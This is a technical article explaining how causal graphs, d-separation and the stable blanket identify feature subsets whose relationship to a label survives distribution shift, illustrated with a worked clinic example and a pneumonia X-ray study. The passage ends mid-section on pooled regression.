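# Choosing features from a causal graph so that a predictor survives distribution shift

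## How a causal graph describes a change in the data

A predictor is a rule, usually fitted by a computer to past examples, for estimating an unknown quantity (the label) from measured ones (the features). The examples come from a source domain, such as one hospital's records, and people then use the predictor in a target domain. Distribution shift means that feature and label values occur together in different proportions in the two domains. It can ruin a predictor, though some shifts are harmless. A causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, can help people tell which shifts are harmful before they have labelled data from the target domain. It can also help them pick features whose relationship to the label will hold there.

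### A pneumonia detector at a new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The model reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from a third, the Indiana University network. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

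Pneumonia labels were far more common at one training hospital, Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays), than at the other, NIH (1.2%). A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone therefore scored 0.861 on the pooled test images. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either training hospital. Most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital, and the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right was an especially strong clue.

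To test whether the gap in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and set the rate at each hospital. With 5% pneumonia at both, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The two Indiana scores have wide, overlapping error bars because the images there included only 39 pneumonia cases, but the increase on the training hospitals is far too large to be noise.

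However, the same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than inside either training hospital. The score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because the network could no longer gain from telling the two hospitals apart. That gain came from a real statistical relationship in the source data, so collecting more data from the same two hospitals, however much, would not have revealed the problem.

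### Structural causal models

To say which relationships can break, we need a description of how the data are generated. A structural causal model provides one. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) defines it as a set of measured variables, a set of unmeasured background variables, a function for each measured variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes, called its parents, and a background term, called noise. The function and the distribution of its noise together make up the variable's mechanism.

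Take an invented example. A clinic wants to predict the severity of a disease, Y. Exposure to some pollutant, X1, causes the disease. Severity in turn drives a symptom score, X3, and a lab reading, X2. The lab reading also rises with W, the time the blood sample spent in storage, and it moves by an amount c that depends on the hospital, perhaps because each hospital calibrates its machine differently. The equations are:

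- Y = X1 + noise
- X3 = Y + noise
- X2 = Y + W + c + noise

Each equation has its own noise term. X1, W and the noise terms are independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Values are on a scale centred at the average, so storage time can be negative. Within each hospital, c is constant. It is set to 0 at the source hospital, so its value at the target hospital is the size of the shift.

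The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrows are X1 → Y, Y → X3, Y → X2 and W → X2. This is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. Y's parent is X1, and its children are X2 and X3. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

The graph also splits the joint distribution into one factor per mechanism:

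P(x1, w, y, x2, x3) = P(x1) · P(w) · P(y | x1) · P(x3 | y) · P(x2 | y, w)

If the lab recalibrates its machine, only the last factor changes. This assumes what Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, calls autonomy, meaning that each mechanism can change while the others stay the same. His example is a garden sprinkler that normally runs according to the season. Switching it on by hand replaces the rule for the sprinkler but not the rule by which water wets the pavement. Without autonomy, a causal graph would be of little use here, since any change of hospital might change every mechanism at once.

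A predictor needs the distribution of Y given the features, which Bayes' rule computes from several of the factors. If one factor changes, this distribution may change too, or the factor may cancel out and leave the prediction unchanged. We can tell which happens by reading independences off the graph.

### Reading independence off the graph

The Markov condition links a causal graph to the data. As Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines define it in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), a variable is independent of everything else that is not its descendant once the values of its parents are known. The condition follows if the noise terms are independent of one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains. A hidden common cause, which is an unmeasured variable that affects two measured ones, makes their noise terms dependent. People show this by drawing a two-headed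 arrow between the two measured variables.

The Markov condition has many consequences that are tedious to derive one by one. A graphical rule called d-separation gives all of them. It determines whether knowing certain variables blocks a path, which is any unbroken route along the arrows, with or against their direction. The answer depends on how the arrows meet at each variable on the path, and the clinic example contains every case.

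In a chain such as X1 → Y → X3, exposure and symptoms are correlated because exposure worsens the disease and the disease produces symptoms. The correlation disappears among patients of equal severity, because knowing Y blocks the chain. Knowing Y also blocks a fork such as X3 ← Y → X2. Symptom score and lab reading rise and fall together because severity drives both, but once severity is known, neither helps predict the other.

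Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, opens a path that was blocked. In Y → X2 ← W, the lab reading is a collider because both arrows point into it. Severity and storage time are independent overall, but they become dependent among patients with the same lab reading, because both affect it. For example, if a reading is high and the sample was stored only briefly, severe disease is the more likely explanation. If the sample was stored for days, the patient may be fairly well.

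The equations show how strong this dependence is. At the source hospital Y has variance 2, W has variance 1 and X2 has variance 4. For jointly normal variables the covariance of Y and W given X2 is

Cov(Y, W | X2) = Cov(Y, W) − Cov(Y, X2) · Cov(W, X2) / Var(X2) = 0 − (2 · 1)/4 = −1/2

which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.58, between two variables that were independent a moment ago.

Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has the same effect, but weaker. Suppose the clinic sees only a noisy copy of X2, R = X2 + noise, where the noise again has variance 1. Then R has variance 5, the covariance of Y and W given R is −2/5, and the correlation is about −0.41. R lies on no path between severity and storage time, and Pearl admits that readers may find it odd for such a variable to open one. But R carries information about X2, so once R is known, higher severity makes a shorter storage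 time more likely. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, gives the usual names for this pattern, "explaining away" and Berkson's paradox. In Pearl's example, a school that admits students for either high grades or musical talent will find the two negatively correlated among its students, even if they are unrelated in the population.

A set of known variables S blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The arrowheads on two-headed arrows count like any others.

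If S d-separates two variables, they are independent given S in every distribution that fits the graph, whatever the functions and noise are. If S leaves a path open, the variables are usually dependent, but effects along different paths can cancel. For example, exposure might worsen a disease directly with strength 1 but also prompt people to take a protective drug that offsets exactly that amount. Exposure and severity would then be independent even though two open paths connect them. Faithfulness assumes that no such cancellation occurs, so the data show only the independences that the graph implies. Pearl defends this assumption on the grounds that cancellation requires exactly tuned numbers, which are unlikely in practice. Many conclusions drawn from a known graph need only the Markov condition. Faithfulness becomes important when someone infers the graph from the data, or claims that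 a relationship must change because some path is open.

### Adding the environment to the graph

To describe how hospitals differ, researchers add an environment node, E, to the graph, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between domains. The clinic example has one such arrow, E → X2.

In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) call the node E a context variable and include it in the joint distribution like any other variable. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) call it a shift variable, draw it as a square, and give it no probability distribution, because it only numbers the domains. Under both treatments, "Y is independent of E given S" means that the distribution of Y given S is the same in every domain,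 and this is guaranteed if S d-separates E from Y.

In the definition that Jalaldoust and colleagues use, an arrow out of E marks a mechanism that might differ between the hospitals, so the graph is still correct if the target hospital also has c = 0. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means the mechanism is the same in both. Leaving out E → X1, E → W, E → Y and E → X3 means assuming that the two hospitals see the same mix of exposures, store samples for equally long, and have patients in whom the disease develops and shows itself in the same way. Anyone who doubts one of these assumptions should add the corresponding arrow.

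Magliacane and colleagues also assume that no measured variable causes the context variable E and that no hidden common cause links E to a measured variable. This is reasonable when E records which gene a laboratory switched off. It is less reasonable for hospitals, because very ill patients may travel to a particular hospital, in which case severity affects which domain a patient ends up in.

### What different shifts look like

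Machine learning researchers name distribution shifts after the parts of the joint distribution that change. The graph shows which causal change produces each kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the label given those features stays the same. Suppose the target hospital serves a more polluted district, and add E → X1 to the clinic graph. Exposure rises, while the mechanism for Y and the distribution of severity given exposure stay the same. Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on which features the predictor uses. It doesn't for a doctor who predicts from the symptom score alone, because patients with the same score tend to have somewhat worse disease in the polluted district.

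Label shift is a change in how common each label value is, while the distribution of the features given the label stays the same. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, draw it as a graph in which the label causes the features and the label's own mechanism varies, which here means E → Y. This changes the probability of the label given the features. For example, a symptom might appear in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. Where one person in ten is ill, someone with the symptom has the disease with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), about 47%. Where one in a hundred is ill, the probability is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), about 7%.

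The third case is a change in one feature's mechanism, as in E → X2. Butler and colleagues give lung cancer screening as an example. If doctors widen the screening criteria, they diagnose some patients earlier, when those patients have lost less weight. The arrow runs from screening policy to weight loss, and a model that learned the old relationship between weight loss and cancer is out of date. The clinic's c is a mild version of this because only the constant in the equation changes, which Subbaswamy and colleagues call a mean shift. The graph shows where a shift enters but not its size or form, so it would look the same if the target hospital's machine doubled its response to severity or reported random numbers.

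The statistical names cannot replace the graph, because one name can cover several causes. A change in the distribution of the label given the features may come from a new mechanism for the label, a hidden common cause that has become more frequent, or a change in who gets into the records. Butler and colleagues point out that each calls for a different repair. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) likewise sorts changes in data over time by the component of the causal model they affect.

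For the pneumonia detector, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest a graph in which the hospital department is a hidden common cause. It affects both whether a patient has pneumonia and the style of the image, such as its orientation and colour coding. The arrow from department to style is the one that varies between sites. The path from style to pneumonia through department is a fork, and nothing blocks it because the department is hidden from the model. Zech and colleagues report details that fit this graph well. Within Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two departments' images without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

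The graph is a hypothesis and probably too simple. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which would add an arrow from E to the label. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully work out which factors were responsible.

Using environment nodes generally requires someone to know or assume where the arrows go. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with skin cancer in two populations that differ in skin tone. One group of symptoms certainly shifts between the populations. Nobody knows whether a second group does, so the graph has a dashed arrow there. No amount of source data can settle this, because the data don't include the target population.

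## How a known graph shows which feature subsets are stable

Anyone who knows the causal graph, including the arrows out of the environment node E, can identify the stable feature subsets by checking which ones d-separate E from the label Y. This requires no data from the target domain.

### The separation test and its proof

If a subset S d-separates E from Y, then P(Y | S = s) is the same in the source and the target for every value s that occurs in both.

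To prove this, let E equal 0 at the source and 1 at the target, and imagine tossing a coin to decide which domain each new patient comes from. E is now an ordinary random variable. The joint distribution of E and the other variables satisfies the Markov condition for the graph, because a mechanism with no arrow from E is the same for both values of E. So d-separation implies that Y is independent of E given S, which means that

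P(y | s, E = 0) = P(y | s) = P(y | s, E = 1)

The left side is the source distribution and the right side is the target distribution. Both sides hold E fixed, so the coin needn't be fair. A model fitted to labelled source data estimates the left side, so it also estimates the right side, even though the target data has no labels.

In the clinic example we can watch the shifted mechanism drop out. To predict severity from exposure X1, storage time W and symptom score X3, take the joint distribution and sum over every value of the lab reading X2. Only the factor P(x2 | y, w) contains x2, and it sums to 1 however the hospital calibrates its machine. This leaves

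P(y | x1, w, x3) ∝ P(y | x1) · P(x3 | y)

where ∝ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing on the right depends on the hospital. If X2 is among the features, however, its factor stays in the formula. That factor varies with y, so it affects the prediction, and it differs between hospitals.

### From policy effects to prediction

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines mention the result briefly in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, in a chapter on predicting the effects of policies such as a higher cigarette tax. Their counterpart of E is an outside variable that switches a population from its ordinary state to one in which a policy has changed some variables. They call P(Y | Z) invariant if it is equal in the two states "wherever they are both defined", and note that d-separation is sufficient for this. They also prove a theorem for checking invariance on the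 ordinary graph, without drawing the outside variable. For the clinic, the theorem gives the same answer as the separation test. Leaving out X2 is safe because neither the label nor any chosen feature is a descendant of X2, but including it is unsafe because the label is one of its parents.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, generalized the idea with selection diagrams, which are causal graphs whose environment nodes, drawn as squares, represent differences between populations. They mainly wanted to carry experimental results from one population to another. Their Theorem 2 states that the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y among people with characteristics Z carries over if Z d-separates Y from the square nodes after all arrows into X are deleted. If there is no treatment, this condition is the same as the separation test.

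Many of the formulas in this theory contain quantities that must be measured in the target population. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) points out that these formulas can't be evaluated without target data. A relationship that passes the separation test needs no new measurements, a property Pearl and Bareinboim call direct transportability.

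*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) applies selection diagrams to prediction and calls choosing a stable subset "graph pruning". Magliacane and colleagues call such a subset a separating set. They describe its invariance as a "trivial observation" and credit both earlier works, because their contribution is a way to look for separating sets when the graph is unknown.

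### The clinic's 16 subsets

The clinic's four features give 16 subsets. The only path between E and Y is E → X2 ← Y. The lab reading X2 is a collider on this path and has no descendants, so the path stays blocked unless the subset contains X2. The eight subsets without X2 therefore pass: the empty set, {X1}, {W}, {X3}, {X1, W}, {X1, X3}, {W, X3} and {X1, W, X3}. The other eight, which contain X2, fail.

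The clinic's equations are linear and its noise is normal, so we can write down the best prediction of severity at each hospital. Here c is the calibration shift at the target.

| Features | Best prediction at the source | Best prediction at the target |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | X1 | X1 |
| X3 | 2·X3/3 | 2·X3/3 |
| X1, X3 | (X1 + X3)/2 | (X1 + X3)/2 |
| X2 | X2/2 | (X2 − c)/2 |
| X2, W | 2(X2 − W)/3 | 2(X2 − W − c)/3 |
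| X1, X2 | (2·X1 + X2)/3 | (2·X1 + X2 − c)/3 |
| X1, W, X2, X3 | (X1 + X2 + X3 − W)/3 | (X1 + X2 + X3 − W − c)/3 |

Storage time is harmless on its own, and knowing it makes the lab reading more informative, which cuts the squared error at the source from 1 to 2/3. But the predictor then gives X2 a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2, so the error caused by the shift grows from c/2 to 2c/3.

A subset that fails the test may be unstable, but it might still work. If the target hospital has c = 0, all 16 subsets carry over. Even when a mechanism does change, its effects might cancel. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) prove that, given the graph, the outcome's conditional mean given any subset that passes is the same in all domains. They note that this is also true of some subsets that fail.

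Which subsets are stable also depends on where the arrows out of E go. If the target hospital serves the more polluted district, the graph also contains E → X1. This creates a second path, E → X1 → Y, which only conditioning on X1 can block. A stable subset must now include X1 and leave out X2, which leaves four: {X1}, {X1, W}, {X1, X3} and {X1, W, X3}. The symptom score is now stable only together with exposure.

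### Adding a feature can break stability or restore it

Conditioning on an extra feature can make a stable relationship unstable, as an example from Pearl and Bareinboim shows. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to use the results in New York City. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers recorded language skills, which improve with age, rather than age itself. Suppose the two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers acquire these skills younger. The average effect of the treatment then carries over unchanged, but the effect among people with a given level of skill does not, because those people are younger in New York. Skill is a collider on the path E → skill ← age → outcome, where E is the city, so conditioning on skill opens the path.

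Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) state the criterion in terms of arrows. They call an arrow unstable if the relationship it represents may differ between domains, so a shift in a variable's mechanism makes every arrow into that variable unstable. P(Y | S) is stable if the label's mechanism is stable and no open path between a feature in S and the label contains an unstable arrow. In the clinic, the unstable arrows are Y → X2 and W → X2. A predictor that uses X2 relies directly on Y → X2.

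In the graph for the pneumonia detector, the unstable arrow runs from the hidden hospital department to the image style, so a model that uses style makes unstable predictions. If someone records the department and gives it to the model, the department blocks the path from style to pneumonia and the predictions become stable again. The empty set and {style, department} are therefore stable, but {style} is not. A search that permanently discarded style after {style} failed would never find {style, department}.

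If both pneumonia and style affect the image, as seems natural, then {image, department} is not stable, because conditioning on the image opens the path E → style → image ← pneumonia. Conditioning on the style as well would block this path, so the repair works only if the model can determine the style exactly, either from a record or from the image itself.

Combining two stable subsets can also produce an unstable one, as Pfister and colleagues note without giving an example. To construct one, change the clinic so that every hospital calibrates the machine for X2 in the same way, and suppose nobody records storage time W. The lab also reports a second substance, K, which has nothing to do with the disease but builds up in stored blood. Hospitals calibrate the machine for K differently:

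- X2 = Y + W + noise
- K = W + k + noise

where k is 0 at the source. The path from E to the label is now E → K ← W → X2 ← Y, with colliders at K and X2. Given K alone, X2 blocks it. Given X2 alone, K blocks it. Given both, nothing does.

K partly indicates how long the sample was stored, so a model with both readings uses K to correct X2. At the source, the best prediction is (4·X2 − 2·K)/7. At the target, this is too low by 2k/7 because the model treats the machine's offset as extra storage time. Either reading alone would be stable. Recording W and adding it would also make the subset stable, since W blocks the path. We therefore have to test each subset as a whole rather than approve features one by one.

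### Transfer bias and incomplete-information bias

A stable subset usually costs some accuracy, because it leaves out features that carry information about the label. Magliacane and colleagues separate this cost from the cost of a broken relationship. They compare a prediction learned at the source from a subset S with the best possible prediction at the target from all features, and split the difference in two:

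total bias = transfer bias + incomplete-information bias

Transfer bias is the best target prediction from S minus the source-learned prediction from S. It is zero if S passes the separation test. Incomplete-information bias is the best target prediction from all features minus the best target prediction from S. Both biases can vary from patient to patient.

In the clinic, a model that uses all four features has no incomplete-information bias, but its transfer bias of −c/3 adds c²/9 to its mean squared error. A model that uses only exposure has no transfer bias, but leaving out the other features adds 2/3 to its error, whatever c is. The full model is therefore better when c² is below 6, or c is between about −2.4 and 2.4. At c = 1 its added error is 0.11, compared with 0.67 for the exposure model. At c = 5 it is 2.8. Other stable subsets add less error than {X1}, and that error is also fixed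 at the clinic, while the error from transfer bias can grow without limit.

Magliacane and colleagues accept that ignoring the shift is sometimes the better choice. Whether it is better depends on c, and the graph gives no information about c.

### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption is that E has no arrow into Y. If it has one, no subset can pass, because conditioning on other variables cannot block a direct arrow. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria state this consequence outright. The assumption rules out label shift, a disease that develops differently in the two populations, and doctors who apply the label by different standards.

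Magliacane and colleagues call the assumption strong, but argue that the task is generally impossible without something like it, because the label's behaviour in the target domain could then be unrelated to the source data. The assumption is easier to defend in some settings than in others. For example, when a laboratory switches off one gene, biologists have good reason to think this directly affects only that gene, so the assumption is reasonable for predicting the activity of any other gene.

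The assumption that E has no direct arrow to Y becomes more plausible as people measure more of the label's causes. In the polluted district, E affects severity through exposure. If the clinic records exposure as X1, the graph contains E → X1 → Y, and conditioning on X1 blocks that path. If the clinic doesn't record it, the same effect appears as an arrow directly from E to Y, and no subset is stable.

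The assumption probably fails for the pneumonia detector. The gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH was far too large for any mix of Mount Sinai's two departments to explain. Something other than the department must differ between the hospitals, such as the kind of patient or the labelling method. Unless that difference is one of the model's inputs, E has an arrow into the label, and recording the department would not be enough.

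The proof also requires the rest of the graph to be right. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that an extra arrow can open a new path and a reversed arrow can turn a chain into a collider. Suppose doctors at the clinic treat patients according to the lab reading, and the treatment eases symptoms. This adds the arrow X2 → X3. The symptom score is now a descendant of the collider X2, so every subset that contains the score fails. Only the empty set, {X1}, {W} and {X1, W} remain stable.

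People who are unsure about an arrow can run the test with and without it. In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, the causes of the disease are a stable subset either way. The causes together with the doubtful group of symptoms are stable only if those symptoms do not shift.

The test also fails if very ill patients travel to a particular hospital, because this adds an arrow from Y to E that no subset can block.

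The proof does not need faithfulness, and the eight subsets without X2 stay stable however the lab's machine changes.

### A stable relationship can come with a larger error

If a subset S passes, Y has the same distribution given S in the source and the target. The conditional mean is therefore also the same, and no other predictor based on S alone has a smaller expected squared error at the target. The size of that error may still differ between source and target.

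Suppose the label is Y = X1 + X1 · noise, where X1 and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from X1 is X1 itself, and its squared error is the average of X1², which is 1. Now suppose exposures vary more in the target population, so that the variance of X1 is 4. The graph is E → X1 → Y, so {X1} passes the test and X1 is still the best prediction, but its squared error rises to 4.

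Magliacane and colleagues state that the source and target errors are equal for a separating set, though only with unlimited data. This example meets their assumptions, but its two errors would differ even with unlimited data. The equality therefore needs a further condition.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the formula that shows what is missing. In any domain, the squared error of the best predictor from a stable subset is

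E[Var(Y | S)]

where this E stands for the average over patients in that domain. The variance of the label at each value of S is the same everywhere, but the domains may contain different proportions of easy and hard cases. The error stays the same if S has the same distribution in both domains, or if the variance does not depend on S. The clinic meets the second condition, because its equations are linear and its noise is normal. More generally, the condition holds when S contains the label's parents and nothing else, and the label equals some function of them plus independent noise.

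Yes-or-no labels rarely meet this condition. Suppose a disease affects 5% of people with low exposure and 50% of people with high exposure at both the source and target hospitals. If 10% of source patients have high exposure, the average squared error of the correct probabilities is 0.9 × 0.0475 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.07. If half the target patients have high exposure, the error there is about 0.15. The probabilities are still correct, but more patients have a 50% risk, which makes their outcomes harder to predict.

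If the target hospital has recorded the features but not the labels, people can still estimate the expected error there. They estimate the variance at each value of S from source data, then average it over the target patients.

### Target values outside the training range

The proof covers only values of S that occur in both domains. If every source patient had an exposure below 5, we cannot learn from the source data what happens at 10, even though the disease mechanism is the same. Kühne and colleagues note that the training data determine the conditional mean if it is continuous and the target values lie within the range that the training domains cover together. Predicting beyond that range requires extra assumptions about the shape of the relationship.

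In practice, a source sample can lack cases at values that the source distribution allows. Exposure at the source follows a normal distribution, so any value is possible, but among 1,000 source patients the expected number with an exposure above 4 is about 0.03. If the average exposure at the target is 4, half of the target patients lie above it. A straight line fitted at the source would still predict well for them, because the true relationship is linear. A random forest predicts by averaging training cases, so its predictions would level off near the highest severities in the source data.

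A model that is too simple can fail even where the two domains overlap. Kostin and colleagues point out that the best linear fit carries over if the true conditional mean is linear. Suppose instead that Y = X1² + noise, and that X1 has variance 1 in both domains but mean 0 at the source and mean 1 at the target. The best straight line is then the constant 1 at the source and 2·X1 at the target. The line changes even though the distribution of Y given X1 does not, because a line can only approximate the curve, and the best approximation depends on which values of X1 are common.

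## From the Markov blanket to the stable blanket

Eight of the clinic's 16 feature subsets pass the separation test, so we still have to choose among them. The empty set passes, but it gives every patient the same prediction. A better choice is the stable subset that keeps the most information about the label. To find it, we can start from the Markov blanket, which holds all the features' information about the label when nothing shifts, and remove whatever makes it unstable.

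### The best features within one domain

*Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2019) defines the Markov blanket as a minimal set of features that makes the label independent of all the others. Under some technical conditions, this set is unique and consists of the label's parents, its children, and the children's other parents (coparents). Kühne and colleagues credit this result to Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* and note that other authors call the same set the Markov boundary.

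The factors of the joint distribution show why these variables are enough. To get the distribution of Y given every feature, multiply all the factors together and rescale. Any factor without y in it has the same value for every y, so it cancels. What remains is the label's own factor and one factor for each child, and these mention only parents, children and coparents. In the clinic example,

P(y | x1, w, x2, x3) ∝ P(y | x1) · P(x3 | y) · P(x2 | y, w)

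The Markov blanket here contains all four features. If the clinic also recorded how far each patient lives from the pollution source, the blanket would exclude that distance, because it affects severity only through exposure. The blanket would also exclude R, the noisy copy of the lab reading, because R adds no information about severity once X2 is known.

Within one domain, the prediction from the Markov blanket is the same as the prediction from all the features together, so adding other features cannot improve it, however we measure error.

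Storage time W is the member people are most likely to miss. It is independent of severity, so ranking features by their correlation with the label would put it last. But adding it to the other three features cuts the squared error in the source domain from 0.4 to 0.33.

If the label comes last in time, it has no children, so the blanket contains only its parents. Yang and colleagues point out that the selected features should then be robust to shifts, as when predicting hard disk failures from earlier sensor readings. This requires that no hidden common cause, such as wear inside the disk, affects both the readings and the failure.

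### Shifted children make the blanket unstable

The clinic's blanket fails the separation test because it contains the lab reading, a child whose own mechanism shifts.

Shifts in parents and coparents do not cause this problem, because their own factors cancel. Suppose both hospitals calibrate the machine the same way, but the target hospital stores samples longer. The graph then has E → W instead of E → X2, and conditioning on W blocks the path E → W → X2 ← Y. The Markov blanket therefore passes the separation test, even though lab readings are higher on average at the target. As long as E has no arrow into the label, the blanket fails the test only if it contains a shifted child.

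In *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021) predict diabetes using patients under 50 as the source and patients aged 50 or over as the target. In their graph, age affects four features. Two of them, slow healing and partial paresis (a partial loss of muscle control), are causes of diabetes, while blurred vision and weakness are effects. The mean squared error on the older patients was 0.29 with all four features and 0.221 with only the two supposed causes. If the labels were coded as 0 and 1, using all four features was worse than using none and predicting 0.5 for every patient, which would have given an error of 0.25.

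The graph is doubtful, though, because doctors usually regard slow healing as a consequence of diabetes. That would make slow healing a shifted child as well, and the smaller set would also fail the test. The example shows that dropping features can help across age groups, but it is weak evidence that using the graph led to the right choice of features.

### Constructing the stable blanket

Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket, which we can read off a known graph in three steps:

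1. Find the shifted children, which are the children of the label that have an arrow from E.
2. Remove them and all their descendants.
3. Take the Markov blanket of the label among the features that remain.

The result contains the label's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

In the clinic, X2 is the only shifted child and has no descendants, so removing it leaves X1, W and X3. X1 is the label's parent, and X3 is the label's only remaining child and has no other parents. The stable blanket is therefore {X1, X3}.

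W drops out along with X2 because it was useful only for correcting X2. Without the lab reading, storage time carries no information about severity. Keeping W would do no harm with unlimited data, since {X1, W, X3} is also stable and gives the same predictions, but with a small sample it adds a coefficient to estimate for no gain. W would stay if it were also a coparent of a child that does not shift, such as the result of a second test on the same stored blood, run on a machine that every hospital calibrates in the same way.

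Pfister and colleagues remark that any subset is unstable if it contains a variable that is in the Markov blanket but not in the stable blanket. This is true of shifted children and their descendants, but not of W, because the subset {W} passes the separation test.

Removing descendants can discard a lot of predictive information. If doctors treat patients according to the lab reading, which adds the arrow X2 → X3, the stable blanket also excludes the symptom score, even though the score's own mechanism is the same at every hospital. This leaves only {X1}.

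The size of the stable blanket depends on where the arrows out of E go. If E has no arrows, or has arrows only into parents and coparents, there is nothing to remove and the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket. If E has an arrow into every feature, all the children are removed and only the causal parents are left. The stable blanket always includes all the parents and lies inside the Markov blanket. Using only the parents, which people sometimes recommend as the safe choice, throws away information whenever some child neither shifts nor descends from a child that does.

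### Why no stable subset predicts better

Pfister and colleagues prove that, among stable subsets, the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error averaged over the domains. They do this by comparing every stable subset with N, the set of all features that remain after step 2.

Every stable subset lies inside N. A removed feature is either a shifted child or a descendant of one, so conditioning on it opens the path E → child ← Y. No other variable on this path could block it again.

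N itself is stable. To see this, follow any path from Y back to E:

- If the path leaves Y through a parent, that parent is in N and blocks it.
- If it leaves through a child in N, there are two cases. Either the child is the middle of a chain, and blocks the path, or it is a collider. If it is a collider, the next variable is another parent of the child. This can't be E, because the child isn't shifted. It must also be in N, because otherwise step 2 would have removed the child along with it. So it blocks the path.
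- If it leaves through a removed child, it starts out along the arrows. But all of E's arrows point away from E, so the path must turn round at a collider somewhere. The first collider is the removed child or one of its descendants. Neither this collider nor anything downstream of it is in N, so the path stays blocked.

The best prediction from N is at least as accurate as the best prediction from any subset of N, because a predictor can ignore extra features. The stable blanket is the Markov blanket within N, so it gives the same predictions as N.

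This proof leaves a small gap. Pfister and colleagues state the theorem for all subsets that give the label the same conditional mean in every domain, and some of these subsets can fail the separation test. The argument that stable subsets lie inside N covers only the subsets that pass the test. Kühne and colleagues recover the theorem by assuming faithfulness.

They also prove a stronger result that doesn't need faithfulness. In every domain, not just on average, the stable blanket's predictor has the lowest expected error of all predictors that don't use the removed features, no matter how those predictors combine the remaining ones. This holds for squared error and for the usual scores for predicted probabilities, such as log loss.

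The stable blanket lies inside the Markov blanket, which also helps when the graph is unknown. Javidian and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include faithfulness, that searching within the Markov blanket is enough to find the best stable subset. If the Markov blanket contains ten of fifty features, this reduces the number of subsets to search from more than 10¹⁵ to 1,024.

### What stability costs the clinic

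The clinic effectively has three independent measurements of severity. Exposure X1 is severity minus noise, the symptom score X3 is severity plus noise, and the corrected lab reading X2 − W is severity plus c plus noise. Each noise term has variance 1, so when k measurements are averaged, noise contributes 1/k to the expected squared error. Averaging all three also adds c²/9, because the transfer bias c in the lab reading shifts the average by c/3.

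The table shows the squared error at the target hospital for models trained at the source, where c = 0.

| Features | Squared error | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (parents) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1, X3 (stable blanket) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 2/5 + c²/25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.40 |
| X1, X2, X3, W (Markov blanket) | 1/3 + c²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |

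Predicting from the stable blanket gives half the error of predicting from the parents at every value of c. The Markov blanket gives an even lower error for small shifts, where |c| is below about 1.22, and it still beats the parents until |c| reaches about 2.45.

The third row shows that a subset other than these named sets can sometimes do better. Without W, the model cannot correct the lab reading, so it gives X2 a weight of 1/5 instead of 1/3, and the shift does less damage. This subset fails the separation test, but it is the best of the four when c is between about 0.97 and 1.58.

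### Pooling several source hospitals

If the source data come from several hospitals with different calibrations, ordinary regression on the pooled data already gives the lab reading less weight. Pfister and colleagues work this out for a model very similar to the clinic. In the clinic itself, suppose the source hospitals' values of c average 0 and have variance V. Pooled regression on all four features gives X2 a weight of

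1/(3 + 2V)

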